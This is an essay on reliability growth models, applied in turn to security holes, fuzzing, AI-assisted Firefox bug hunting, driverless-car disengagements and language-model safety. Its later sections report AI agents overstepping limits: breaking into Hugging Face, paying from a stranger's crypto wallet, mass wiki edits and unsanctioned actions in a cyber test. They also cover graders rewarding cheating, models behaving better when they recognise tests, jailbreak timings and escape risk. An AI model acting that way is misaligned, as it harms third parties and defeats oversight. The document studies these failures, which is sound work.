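This is good evidence for a slow decline but weaker evidence for a logarithm. The record is short, and it uses calendar time, which Musa had rejected for ordinary failures. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they couldn't measure how many people were searching for holes, how long they spent or how skilled they were. Reports would decline if researchers lost interest in old code, even with plenty of holes left to find.

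*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined a decade of security holes and found that factors outside the software affected the discovery rate much more than the software's quality did. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people committing security repairs to Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of repairs. This could be because more people find more holes or because more holes take more people to repair. The Register (2006) reported on a rival S-shaped curve, based on the idea that people find few holes in a new product while it has few users and nobody knows it well.

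Ozment published an analysis of OpenBSD, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, in 2005. According to a note later added to the paper, a larger data set showed that the depletion of vulnerabilities started later and proceeded more slowly than he had first estimated.

Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They counted 263 holes, 114 of them found after the earlier study. Ozment and Schechter's fitted curve predicts about 82 more foundational holes over those years. The 114 include holes in newer code, so that count can't confirm the prediction, but a total well below 82 would have counted against it.

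Shi and colleagues also studied 1,630 holes in the Firefox web browser between 2011 and 2020. In both products the number of known holes per line of code fell from release to release, though new code was not reliably safer than old. Part of this fall may be an illusion, because people had less time to find holes in recent releases. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this for the last few releases, but earlier ones may be affected too, because some holes stay hidden for much longer. Half of the Firefox holes they studied had lasted less than 308 days and nine tenths less than 4.2 years, not counting holes that nobody had found by 2020.

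### Machines that double for each new hole

Fuzzing tests a program by using another program, called a fuzzer, to feed it large numbers of partly random inputs and watch for crashes. A computer can count the inputs, which provides the measure of effort that the OpenBSD record lacks.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on 294 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They wanted to know how many more security holes a tester would find with more machines. They treated two machines as one machine that tries twice as many inputs a minute. This let them divide all the times in a recorded run by two, four or eight instead of running larger experiments.

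Each time the number of machines doubled, testers found about the same number of additional holes. To find one more hole in the same time, a tester might need twice as many machines. Finding the same holes faster was much easier, since twice as many machines found them in half the time.

This is the logarithmic model with effort written as a function of discoveries. After a long search, the effort needed to reach μ discoveries is nearly proportional to e^(θμ), so finding each further hole multiplies the total effort needed by about e^θ. If M machines run for a fixed time t, the total effort is Mt, so M must grow by the same factor. Doubling the machines for each hole corresponds to θ = ln 2, or about 0.69.

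Under the model, to find k new holes every month, a team has to multiply its total effort by e^(θk) each month. With θ = 0.02, finding 35 holes a month requires doubling that total every month. After a year, the team would have done about 4,000 times as much searching as at the start.

A finite supply of holes can produce these results. One of Böhme and Falk's test collections contained 25 programs, each with at least one known hole, and the fuzzer stopped at the first crash in each program. The count could not exceed 25, but it followed the straight line closely over the range they tested. Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with a finite stock of holes whose chances of discovery differ enormously. In their simulation of 1,000 holes, these chances are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the same spread that produces Musa and Okumoto's curve.

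Böhme and Falk also give an example involving Google, which fuzzes software on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose Google stops finding holes at that scale, then uses 2.5 million machines for a month and finds and repairs five holes. They estimate that an attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on 5 million machines for a month has at most about a 15 percent chance of finding another.

That seems too low. Five holes for a hundredfold increase is 5/ln 100, or 1.09 holes for each factor of e. The attacker's search is twice as long as Google's, so the formula for attackers gives 1.09 × ln 3, or about 1.2 new holes, and a 70 percent chance of at least one. For an attacker with 250 million machines, the formula gives 5.0, which matches Böhme and Falk's figure. Even an attacker with no more machines than Google would have about an even chance of finding a new hole, because a random search can easily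 miss a hole that a second search of the same length finds.

The straight line also holds only for a fixed search method. Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, and one replied that better tools can reduce the effort of finding a given hole by orders of magnitude. AI models did this for Firefox in 2026.

### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, repaired about 20 to 30 security holes a month in 2025. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) puts the average at 21.5. In February 2026 Mozilla began to search the code with models from the AI company Anthropic. The first, Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 repairs in Firefox 148. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 more, which Mozilla repaired in Firefox 150, as it announced on 21 April in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026). (A zero-day is a hole that attackers can use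 before the developers know about it.)

The following month, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reported 423 repairs for April. These included the 271, another 41 holes reported by outsiders, and 111 that Mozilla had found itself, about a third of them with fuzzing and other older techniques. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them.

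Mozilla's system instructed the model to look for a fault in a particular file and to build a test case that demonstrated it. One hole had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. Fuzzers had missed a third, in the handling of tables, for years because it appeared only when a page used an unusual setting and more than 65,535 rows.

In its April announcement, Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that it would soon be possible to find them all. The second claim is the important one, because any program has a finite number of faults. Mozilla had so far seen no kind of hole that people could find and the AI model could not, and the model had found none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla takes this as a sign that future models won't uncover entirely new kinds of hole, because Firefox is built in modules that people can understand.

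This is a reasonable argument about kinds of holes, but it gives little evidence of how many there are. A model that can recognise every kind of hole may still miss many of the rarest examples. In May, Mozilla itself said that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden faults. It also warned that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case new faults might appear as fast as better tools found the old ones.

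AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* agrees that the number of security holes is finite but argues that the industry is nowhere near finding them all. In AISLE's view, each more capable model makes it possible to find a new set of holes and reveals how many harder ones remain. AISLE is a vendor with a commercial interest in the question.

The size of April's haul doesn't settle this. Suppose that discoveries in Firefox follow a logarithm, and that by the end of 2025 people had done between 5 and 15 years' worth of searching at that year's pace. Finding 423 more would then take the equivalent of another 21 to 23 months at the same pace. That would be a large amount of work for one month but only a modest step along the curve. (This ignores holes in new code, which would make the step smaller still.)

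Mozilla noticed a marked rise in reports from outsiders during the same months, which is one sign that the stock of security holes was not close to running out. The outsiders may also have had better tools, but they were still finding holes that Mozilla's own search had not yet removed.

An attacker also usually needs two holes to take over Firefox. The browser runs the code for each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the machine, so the attacker needs one hole to take control of that process and another to escape from it. If the attacker has an independent 39 percent chance of finding each, the chance of finding both is 15 percent.

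Design changes can also block a whole class of attacks. After several researchers had escaped the sandbox by altering certain shared objects, Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default. Its logs contain many failed attempts by the AI model to use the same route. Changes like this make users safer even if nobody knows how many holes remain.

### What running out would look like

To test whether security holes are running out, a team could search the repaired code again with the same tools and a budget equal to that of all its earlier searches combined, then count the new holes. Under the logarithmic model, this search finds (1/θ) ln 2 new holes, however much searching came before. If few holes remain, the count drops towards zero.

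The table illustrates this for θ = 0.02. The finite stock has 50 holes for each factor-of-e increase in the average time it takes to find a given hole, up to H hours for the rarest.

| Search so far | Holes left, finite stock | New holes from an equal search, finite stock | New holes from an equal search, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H/16 | 113 | 32 | 35 |
| H/4 | 52 | 24 | 35 |
| H/2 | 28 | 17 | 35 |
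| H | 11 | 9 | 35 |
| 2H | 2.4 | 2.3 | 35 |
| 4H | 0.2 | 0.2 | 35 |

A count of 35 typically varies by about 6 by chance, so the first row would look like logarithmic growth. By the second row, with about 50 holes left, a team might start to suspect that the stock was running out. It could tell clearly only in the last few doublings.

For Firefox, this would require records of both the holes found and the effort spent finding them, such as the number of model runs on each file. The count would have to restart with each new model, since a hole that takes one model a year to find might take another an hour. It would also have to separate holes in old code from those in new code, as Ozment and Schechter did. A browser that gains 20 holes a month could yield 20 discoveries a month indefinitely, even if no holes were left in the old code.

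Monthly totals are much less useful. If Mozilla's repairs fell back to 20 a month, there might be almost no security holes left, or the team might have searched less. Under the logarithmic model, a steady search would also produce a fall.

Whether security holes run out matters because AI makes searching easier for attackers too. Mozilla argues that easier discovery favours defenders, since attackers could previously spend months of human effort on finding one hole that automated tools had missed. On a logarithmic curve, though, if both sides search a thousand times as much, the attacker finds just as many new holes as before. With θ = 0.02, an attacker with a tenth of the defenders' effort finds 4.8 new holes on average. With the finite stock in the table, the same attacker finds fewer than 0.1 once the defenders have searched for 4H hours. Until then, defenders gain mainly by searching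 more than attackers or by getting the better tool first, as Mozilla did when it received an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

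## 2018–2026: fits to driverless cars and machine-learning services

Firms that test driverless cars in California must report how far the cars drove as well as how often a human had to take over. Researchers who count security holes rarely have a comparable record of how much searching went into finding them. The cars rely on machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by programmers. Bastani, Chen and Tsao adapted the logarithmic model to artificial intelligence programs in 1993. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) knew of no other growth model made specifically for software of this kind.

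### What California counts

California's Department of Motor Vehicles lets firms test driverless cars on public roads with a person in the driver's seat. Each year, every firm reports its disengagements, the times that person took over because the car gave a warning or the person thought it unsafe to continue. It also reports how many miles each car drove itself each month. Firms report collisions separately, within ten days.

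Disengagements don't correspond exactly to failures in Musa's sense, because a nervous driver may take over when the car would have coped, and a mistake that the driver doesn't notice goes unrecorded. Zhao and colleagues warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that the disengagement rate is not an indicator of safety. One reason they give is that drivers may come to trust the software as it improves and become worse at taking over when they need to. The rate would then fall partly because drivers were missing dangers.

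Miles replace execution time. They work better than days because early testing was irregular, but a mile of empty road exercises the software less than a mile of downtown San Francisco. The reports also omit simulation, private test tracks and driving in other states. Merkel (2018) notes in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* that Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, which required no such reports.

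### The first fits

Merkel compared the logarithmic model with the bounded, S-shaped Gompertz curve, using data from the two firms that had tested the most in California. Waymo had driven over 1.4 million miles there since 2014 and General Motors' Cruise about 141,000 since 2015, while no other firm had reached 10,000.

The logarithmic curve was typically within 2.5 disengagements of the running total for both firms. The Gompertz curve was off by 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. When Merkel used only the first two thirds of the months, his software could not find a plausible Gompertz curve. The logarithmic curve gave reasonable forecasts, a little too low for Waymo and too high for Cruise.

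Merkel fitted the curves by least squares because the reports did not give the distance at which each disengagement happened, which he thought ruled out the usual maximum likelihood method. That method also works on monthly counts, since the model gives each month's count a Poisson distribution with a known average. Least squares treats the errors in the running totals as independent, but each total includes all the earlier months, so one bad month shifts every later point. His confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

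Zhao and colleagues fitted eight growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months, and checked each forecast against the next event, as Littlewood's group had done. The logarithmic model's forecasts were the best calibrated. After recalibration, most of the models agreed on a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. The researchers had only monthly totals, so they placed the events at random within each month. This makes the short gaps between events look like those of a Poisson process whether or not the real gaps did, so the result mainly tests the long-run trend.

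### Four fleets, 479 disengagements

From December 2017 the reports gave the exact date of every disengagement. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) analysed the next two years of data for four firms. They fitted the logarithmic model, the Gompertz curve, and the Weibull curve, the bounded formula that narrowly beat the logarithmic model on Musa's System 1. The fourth model was a spline, a flexible curve made of smooth pieces. The last four columns give each model's AIC, where lower is better.

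| Firm | Disengagements | Thousand miles | Logarithmic | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710 | 2769.8 | 2769.7 | 2770.6 | 2756.2 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279 | 2051.3 | 2047.4 | 2048.3 | 2046.1 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191 | 499.8 | 504.6 | 498.7 | 479.7 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98 | 687.7 | 689.6 | 689.4 | 688.8 |

The logarithmic model had the lowest AIC only for Zoox, where the best estimate of θ was zero. At that value the model gives a constant rate, here 0.59 disengagements per thousand miles, which describes software that was not improving. A constant-rate model has one parameter fewer, so its AIC would have been 2 points lower.

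Across all four firms, the Weibull curve's total AIC is 1.5 points better than the logarithmic model's, and the Gompertz curve's is 2.7 points worse. These data can't show whether the total number of disengagements has a ceiling. With the published parameters, the Gompertz curve for Waymo implies that a fleet driving Waymo's average of 3,700 miles a day would have only about 100 more disengagements, however long it kept driving. Yet the curve's AIC for Waymo differs from the logarithmic model's by less than 0.1.

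Merkel's clear preference for the logarithmic model over the Gompertz curve therefore did not carry over. This may be partly because he measured progress in miles, whereas Hong and colleagues let the rate per mile change with calendar days, so a fleet would improve even while parked for a month. That is more plausible if engineers spend the month fixing problems they found in simulation, but it is not the process Musa and Okumoto described.

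### The 2026 reanalysis

The same records are now in a public collection, which *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) applied a simpler method to them. They counted each firm's monthly disengagements and estimated a constant percentage change in the rate per mile.

They also checked the Poisson assumption, under which the variance of a monthly count equals its average. The variance was about 1.1 times the predicted value for Cruise and Zoox, which is close enough, but twice that value for Waymo and three times for Pony AI. Waymo and Pony AI are also the two firms for which the spline beat every growth curve by more than 13 points. Either their disengagements came in clusters, or the rate rose and fell in ways a steadily improving curve cannot fit. Pony AI's early record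 is especially fragile because all the events in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

After allowing for the extra variation, Pan and colleagues found that the rate fell by 7 percent a month for Cruise and 14 percent for Pony AI, and was flat for Zoox. Waymo's rate fell by an estimated 2 percent a month, but they could not distinguish this from no change. The 2021 analysis, by contrast, had counted Waymo among the improving firms.

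These trends allow a rough check on the logarithmic model. After long testing, its failure intensity is inversely proportional to the total distance driven. Waymo's total in California rose from 1.4 million miles to about 4.1 million during the two years, so its rate should have fallen by up to 66 percent. Cruise's total rose tenfold, so its rate should have fallen by up to 90 percent. The monthly trends for Cruise add up to a fall of 82 percent, with a 95 percent range of 69 to 90, which agrees well with the model. For Waymo they add up to a fall of 40 percent, but the range runs from a fall of 72 percent to a rise of 28 percent. Even with 224 events, that range is too wide to provide a useful test of the model.

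### Crashes

Merkel discusses an earlier study of California accident reports, which found that accidents up to 2017 had risen in proportion to distance driven. The crash rate was therefore flat while disengagements were becoming rarer. He suggests that safety drivers prevented many crashes early on, and that other road users caused some crashes that no software could have avoided.

Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, used crash reports directly and assumed a constant crash rate instead of a growth curve. By February 2024 Waymo's cars without a test driver had covered 1.24 million miles in San Francisco and had been in 21 reported crashes. Jäger and colleagues judged the car at fault in five of them, at most two of which carried a meaningful risk of injury. They estimated that human ride-hail drivers in the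 city caused one crash of that severity every 170,000 miles, and concluded that the cars were at least as reliable as the human drivers.

With two injury crashes, Jäger and colleagues' formula gives 95 percent confidence in an average of at least 197,000 miles between such crashes. A third would have lowered that bound to 160,000 miles, below the human figure. The researchers had to assign blame themselves, from reports that often lacked details such as speed.

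Testing a driverless car's rate of fatal crashes requires much longer distances. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in 2013, and a driverless car would have to travel 275 million miles without one to show with 95 percent confidence that it does no worse. Under Zhao and colleagues' version of conservative Bayesian inference, the distance falls to 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90 percent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, but rises to 476 million if the assessor is only 10 percent sure. All three figures assume that the car stays the same throughout.

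### Outages in machine-learning services

Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, studied seven years of outages in machine-learning services that reach billions of devices. Yim describes the logarithmic model but does not fit it to the outages. He objects that most growth models assume a fixed number of faults, while engineers who update a service every day or week keep adding new ones. This is a fair criticism of the basic model, but the logarithmic model does not make that assumption. A better reason to leave it out is that its failure rate can only fall, while these outages both rose and fell.

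Yim instead compared four ways of forecasting the next month's count. The simplest repeats the last month's count. A moving average takes the mean of recent months, and an autoregressive model takes a weighted combination of them. The fourth, TimesFM, is a neural network that its developers had already trained on many other time series. The table gives each method's average error as a percentage of the mean monthly number of outages over the seven years.

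| Method | Error over six years | Error in the last two years |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 17.6% | 12.8% |
| Moving average | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Last month's figure | 21.7% | 17.2% |
| Autoregressive | 22.0% | 14.8% |

TimesFM was slightly more accurate than the other methods over the six years when each used its best window. With six months of history instead of seven, it would have been slightly less accurate than the moving average. It had a clearer lead of 12 percent on squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily. The moving average was the most accurate in the last two years, when the counts were steadier. It was also closest when Yim forecast a whole year of outages caused by experiments on the service, with an error of 2 percent compared with 6 for the autoregressive model and 9 for TimesFM.

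The data give outages per month, so they can't show whether the services became more reliable per request. A service that doubled its traffic but had the same number of outages each month would look unchanged.

### When a repair replaces the program

In growth models a repair removes a single fault, but retraining a neural network can change its output for any input. Retraining might fix many kinds of mistake at once, or bring back old ones. Miller's explanation of the logarithm relies on separate faults, each with its own constant failure rate, so it is hard to apply to neural networks even where the curve fits.

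Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zakaria Faddi and others repeatedly retrained an image classifier while attacking it with altered pictures. Its accuracy sometimes fell before recovering. Jäger and colleagues found a similar pattern in disengagements that Waymo attributed to software problems. Among cars that entered service between December 2020 and November 2021, the rate of these disengagements rose at first and dropped after about six months. A power-law growth curve fitted badly, and a logarithmic curve would have too. The rate of disengagements that Waymo attributed to the cars' perception of their surroundings did not improve. The disengagement reports don't name software versions, so nobody outside Waymo can match the changes to particular updates.

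Frequent new versions may make the model fit poorly even when the software uses no machine learning. Meskini, Nassif and Capretz (2021), in *Reliability Models for Smartphone Applications*, collected crash logs from two phone apps, Skype for a year and Vtok for two months, while the developers were releasing new versions. The logarithmic model fitted neither app. But the logs recorded dates rather than hours of use, which could explain the poor fit instead.

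The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful. In a simulated driving system that Pan and colleagues discuss, errors in one perception module caused errors in others, and models that left out this dependence fitted worse.

The operational profile also changes. Merkel expected firms to begin in easy conditions and move on to bad weather and heavier traffic, which could keep the disengagement rate up even as the software improved. Firms also have some control over the disengagement count. Merkel warned that if regulators set a maximum rate, a firm might tell its drivers not to take over in marginal cases. This would improve the fitted curve but make the cars more dangerous.

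Zhao and colleagues think growth models are useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. Even if a model's past forecasts were accurate, its next forecast is for software that has just changed. If the latest update made the car much worse, the forecast would stay the same until the next failure. The next disengagement might take a few thousand miles, but a forecast of fatal crashes would not change until someone had died.

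For most other AI systems, a growth curve cannot be fitted to the public data. According to Pan and colleagues, collections of AI incident reports help to identify causes but cannot give failure rates, because they don't record how much people used the systems. Pan and colleagues want developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, to log hours of work or the number of tool calls alongside each failure. Each new version would count as a repair, and developers could compare the failure rate before and after it.

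## 2023–2026: calling an AI system safe when failures have no final number

The logarithmic model suggests a short argument against trying to make an AI system safe by repairing its failures:

1. Developers repair the failures they observe.
2. Each repair lowers the failure rate by less than the one before.
3. The expected number of failures has no ceiling.
4. Therefore no number of repairs produces a system that never fails.
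5. A system is safe only if it never fails.
6. Therefore no number of repairs produces a safe system.

The argument is valid as far as step 4, which needs only step 3, because an unlimited expected count makes another failure certain. But the benefits of repairs can shrink even when the count is limited. For example, the imaginary program with ten bad faults and ninety mild ones could fail at most 100 times.

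The conclusion doesn't require an unlimited count either. If developers stop repairing a system that has one fault left, and users keep supplying inputs that could trigger it, the system will eventually fail again. Since a failure record can't show whether the count has a ceiling, a careful sceptic would make a weaker claim that is much harder to dispute: nobody can know from repairs alone that a system will never fail again.

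Step 5 equates "safe" with "never fails". By that standard no airliner is safe, because certifiers accept a small chance of catastrophic failure. It also treats all failures alike, so a chatbot that misspells a name would be as unsafe as one that helps somebody make a weapon.

### Endless failures and a small risk

A system can fail without end and still be unlikely ever to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that a share s of failures is catastrophic at first, and that this share then falls in proportion to the failure intensity, perhaps because developers work hardest on the dangerous kinds. The intensity of catastrophic failures is then sλ²/λ0. Adding this up over all the running time after τ gives the expected number of catastrophes still to come:

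s/[θ(1 + λ0θτ)].

The expected number of catastrophic failures is finite, although the expected number of all failures is not. In the earlier worked example, the program starts with 10 failures an hour and θ = 0.02. If one failure in a hundred is catastrophic at first, the expected number of future catastrophic failures is 0.5 when testing begins and 0.0025 after 1,000 hours of testing and repair. From then on, the program would have a 99.75 percent chance of never failing catastrophically, although it would go on failing in other ways forever.

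The assumption is generous, since the dangerous share can also rise during testing. If the share stays constant, a catastrophe is certain eventually, but it can take a very long time. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe between now and the year shown. It is for a system that has already run for a year and continues at the same pace, with repairs and θ = 0.02.

| Share of failures that are catastrophic | By year 10 | By year 100 | By year 10,000 |
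|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 8.8% |

The expected number of catastrophes has no upper limit in either row, yet most people would judge the two systems very differently. But the figures are sensitive to growth in use. If total running time doubled every year, the 2.3 percent chance by year 10 would rise to 6 percent.

### Repairs to a language model

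All these figures assume that failures follow the logarithmic curve. A brief search found no published study that fits a reliability growth model to the failures of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and AI agents.

Related work mostly assumes that the AI model does not change. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without failure, with each task drawn independently from an operational profile. That definition does not account for repairs. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines 705 failures reported by users of three open-source model families, and stresses the fragility of the software stack that runs the models. A reliability growth curve might suit that software better than the models themselves, because the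 software is ordinary code with separate faults.

As with other neural networks, retraining a language model doesn't remove just one fault. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Zhao also discusses a study in which Zhou and colleagues compared models with and without extra training to follow instructions. The models with extra training gave more correct and more stable answers, but they also refused less often and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible. People who checked the answers overlooked some of the errors. The number of wrong answers could therefore have fallen while the remaining ones became harder to catch.

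It is also unclear what would count as one fault. Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao also cites, changed the format of a prompt without changing its meaning, and one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. A developer who corrects the answer to one version of a prompt can't assume the correction covers the others.

In Musa and Okumoto's model, missing a failure only postpones its repair, but AI training can make a missed failure more likely to happen again. AI developers use automated graders to reward a model for completing tasks, and a grader that doesn't detect cheating rewards it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested this as a cause of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

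Some repairs limit what an AI model can do without changing the model itself. OpenAI told Forlini's readers that it had blocked models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation. If the block works, it prevents a class of failures, including kinds nobody has seen yet, and the improvement is far larger than a curve fitted to earlier repairs would predict.

A new version may also start a new failure curve. Zhao counts the model's weights, its instructions, its filters and the documents it can retrieve as parts of the system under assessment, and a change to any of them can make earlier evidence less relevant. In the worked example, the logarithmic model predicts 152 failures in the first 100 hours and 265 in the first 1,000. If developers replaced the program every 100 hours with one that started at 10 failures an hour, the total after 1,000 hours would be 1,520. Real successors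 presumably keep some of the improvements, but the old version's curve doesn't show how many.

### Users, attackers and a moving profile

The operational profile matters at least as much for language models as it did for call forwarding. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading comprehension test and 55.2 percent on another. If nine-tenths of a user's questions were like the easier test and the rest were like the harder one, 13 percent of the answers would be wrong. If the proportions were reversed, 41 percent would be wrong.

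Attackers change the inputs on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the experts needed 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one leading system and over 7 hours in another released six months later. They defeated the safeguards of every system they tested.

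A fortyfold increase in effort is a real gain, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. But a comparison of two different systems isn't enough to establish the shape of a growth curve. Later systems also weren't reliably better protected. Basic attacks worked on some recent ones, and protection was usually weaker outside biology. Across the models in one public competition, general ability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers had put into safeguards.

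Failures that follow a successful attack are not independent. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and then publishes it, thousands of people can use it the same afternoon. A Poisson model fitted to the quiet months before would give almost no warning of this.

### From a thousand queries to ninety thousand

Even if the model and the mix of users stay the same, a typical test has only hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send deployed models billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures that such a test would miss.

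Jones and colleagues' method relies on language models answering partly at random. The same query may get a harmless answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one once. They call the probability that a given query gets a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability, p. By measuring p, a tester can learn about a query's risk even if it never produces a dangerous answer during the test.

They convert each p into a score,

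ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. For the most dangerous queries, the highest score to expect among n queries rises in a straight line with ln n. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same fraction.

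For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The logarithm of p has shrunk to two-thirds of its size. If it shrinks to two-thirds again with each further tenfold increase in queries, p is about 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 0.017 for the worst of 100,000.

On that curve, an average query produces a dangerous answer about once in 750,000 attempts. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no dangerous answers, but 10 million queries in use would produce about 13. Roughly 90% of those would come from the most dangerous 0.1% of queries, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the tail of the distribution.

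Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on two Claude models and their base versions, using queries that sought dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. These forecasts, made by fitting a line to the ten highest scores, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts made by fitting a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72 percent of the time.

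The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of over 3,000 on average. Longer tests gave more accurate forecasts. With 900 queries, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts for 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten.

These results show that a test without failures can still contain usable evidence about rare failures, which Butler and Finelli did not have. But the forecasts assume that the queries in use resemble those in the test and that attackers don't learn from failed attempts. The largest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues report is a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Their logarithm also describes a different process from Musa and Okumoto's, namely how the worst query gets worse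 as people try more queries on an unchanged model. A developer would have to measure the elicitation probabilities again after each repair.

### Nineteen incidents and no running time

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up a public page of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. The page listed 19 cases by 16 October 2026, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. In one case, on 26 June, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to complete a task. OpenAI discovered this in September.

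The count comes with no measure of how long the agents had run, so nobody can turn it into a failure rate. It can't show a trend either. Forlini reports that OpenAI typically took months to discover or disclose the incidents, so many from August and September would still have been missing from the list in mid-October. The list therefore doesn't show that things have improved since May and June, when most of its incidents happened.

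Publication rules also affect the number. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) reports that the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework appeared in September. OpenAI left out another case because it resembled cases it had already published, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. In that case, agents made a reported 15,000 edits to a German wiki.

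Lists by outsiders have the same problem. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents* partly by searching public documents. That search found 24 incidents, 21 in reports that Anthropic publishes with its models and 3 in an OpenAI blog post. The difference probably reflects what the two companies chose to publish more than how often their agents failed.

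Even when a company has a total to divide by, the failure rate can vary enormously depending on which total it chooses. Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three. It then came across another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

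Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is a rate of one in about 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, largely because the larger set includes transcripts in which a model could not reach the internet. Neither rate describes ordinary use, where the safeguards switched off for the tests would normally be running.

A cleaner figure comes from one of AISI's own tests, in which it asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent range for the underlying rate is about 11 to 35 percent. Even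 the low end of that range is alarming, but the result applies to one model and one kind of task.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Test results also fail to carry over to real use if a model behaves better when it detects a test. Ordinary programs can do this only if someone writes them to. UK AISI cites research showing that AI models can sometimes tell tests from real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the scenario AISI had used, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test.

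More tests of the same kind wouldn't settle this. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is safe, a 45 percent chance that it is dangerous in a way the tests would reveal, and a 5 percent chance that it is dangerous only outside the tests. A long run of clean tests rules out the second possibility. The chance that the model is safe then rises to 91 percent, but the chance that it is dangerous only outside the tests also rises, from 5 percent to 9. Further clean tests change neither figure.

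A model can also mistake a real system for a simulation. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to real systems. Some of the models' behaviour may have depended on believing that nothing was real, so it is uncertain evidence of how they would act if they knew the systems were real.

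### A catastrophe that need happen only once

Repairing ordinary faults after they cause failures works because someone is still there to repair them and later users benefit. An AI system that permanently escaped human control, or helped someone start a devastating epidemic, might leave no such opportunity. Developers can fit a curve to lesser failures, but a record without catastrophes only sets an upper limit on the share of failures that are catastrophic. After 1,000 lesser failures, that limit is still about 0.3 percent, so the next 1,000 failures could include three catastrophes and still be consistent with the record.

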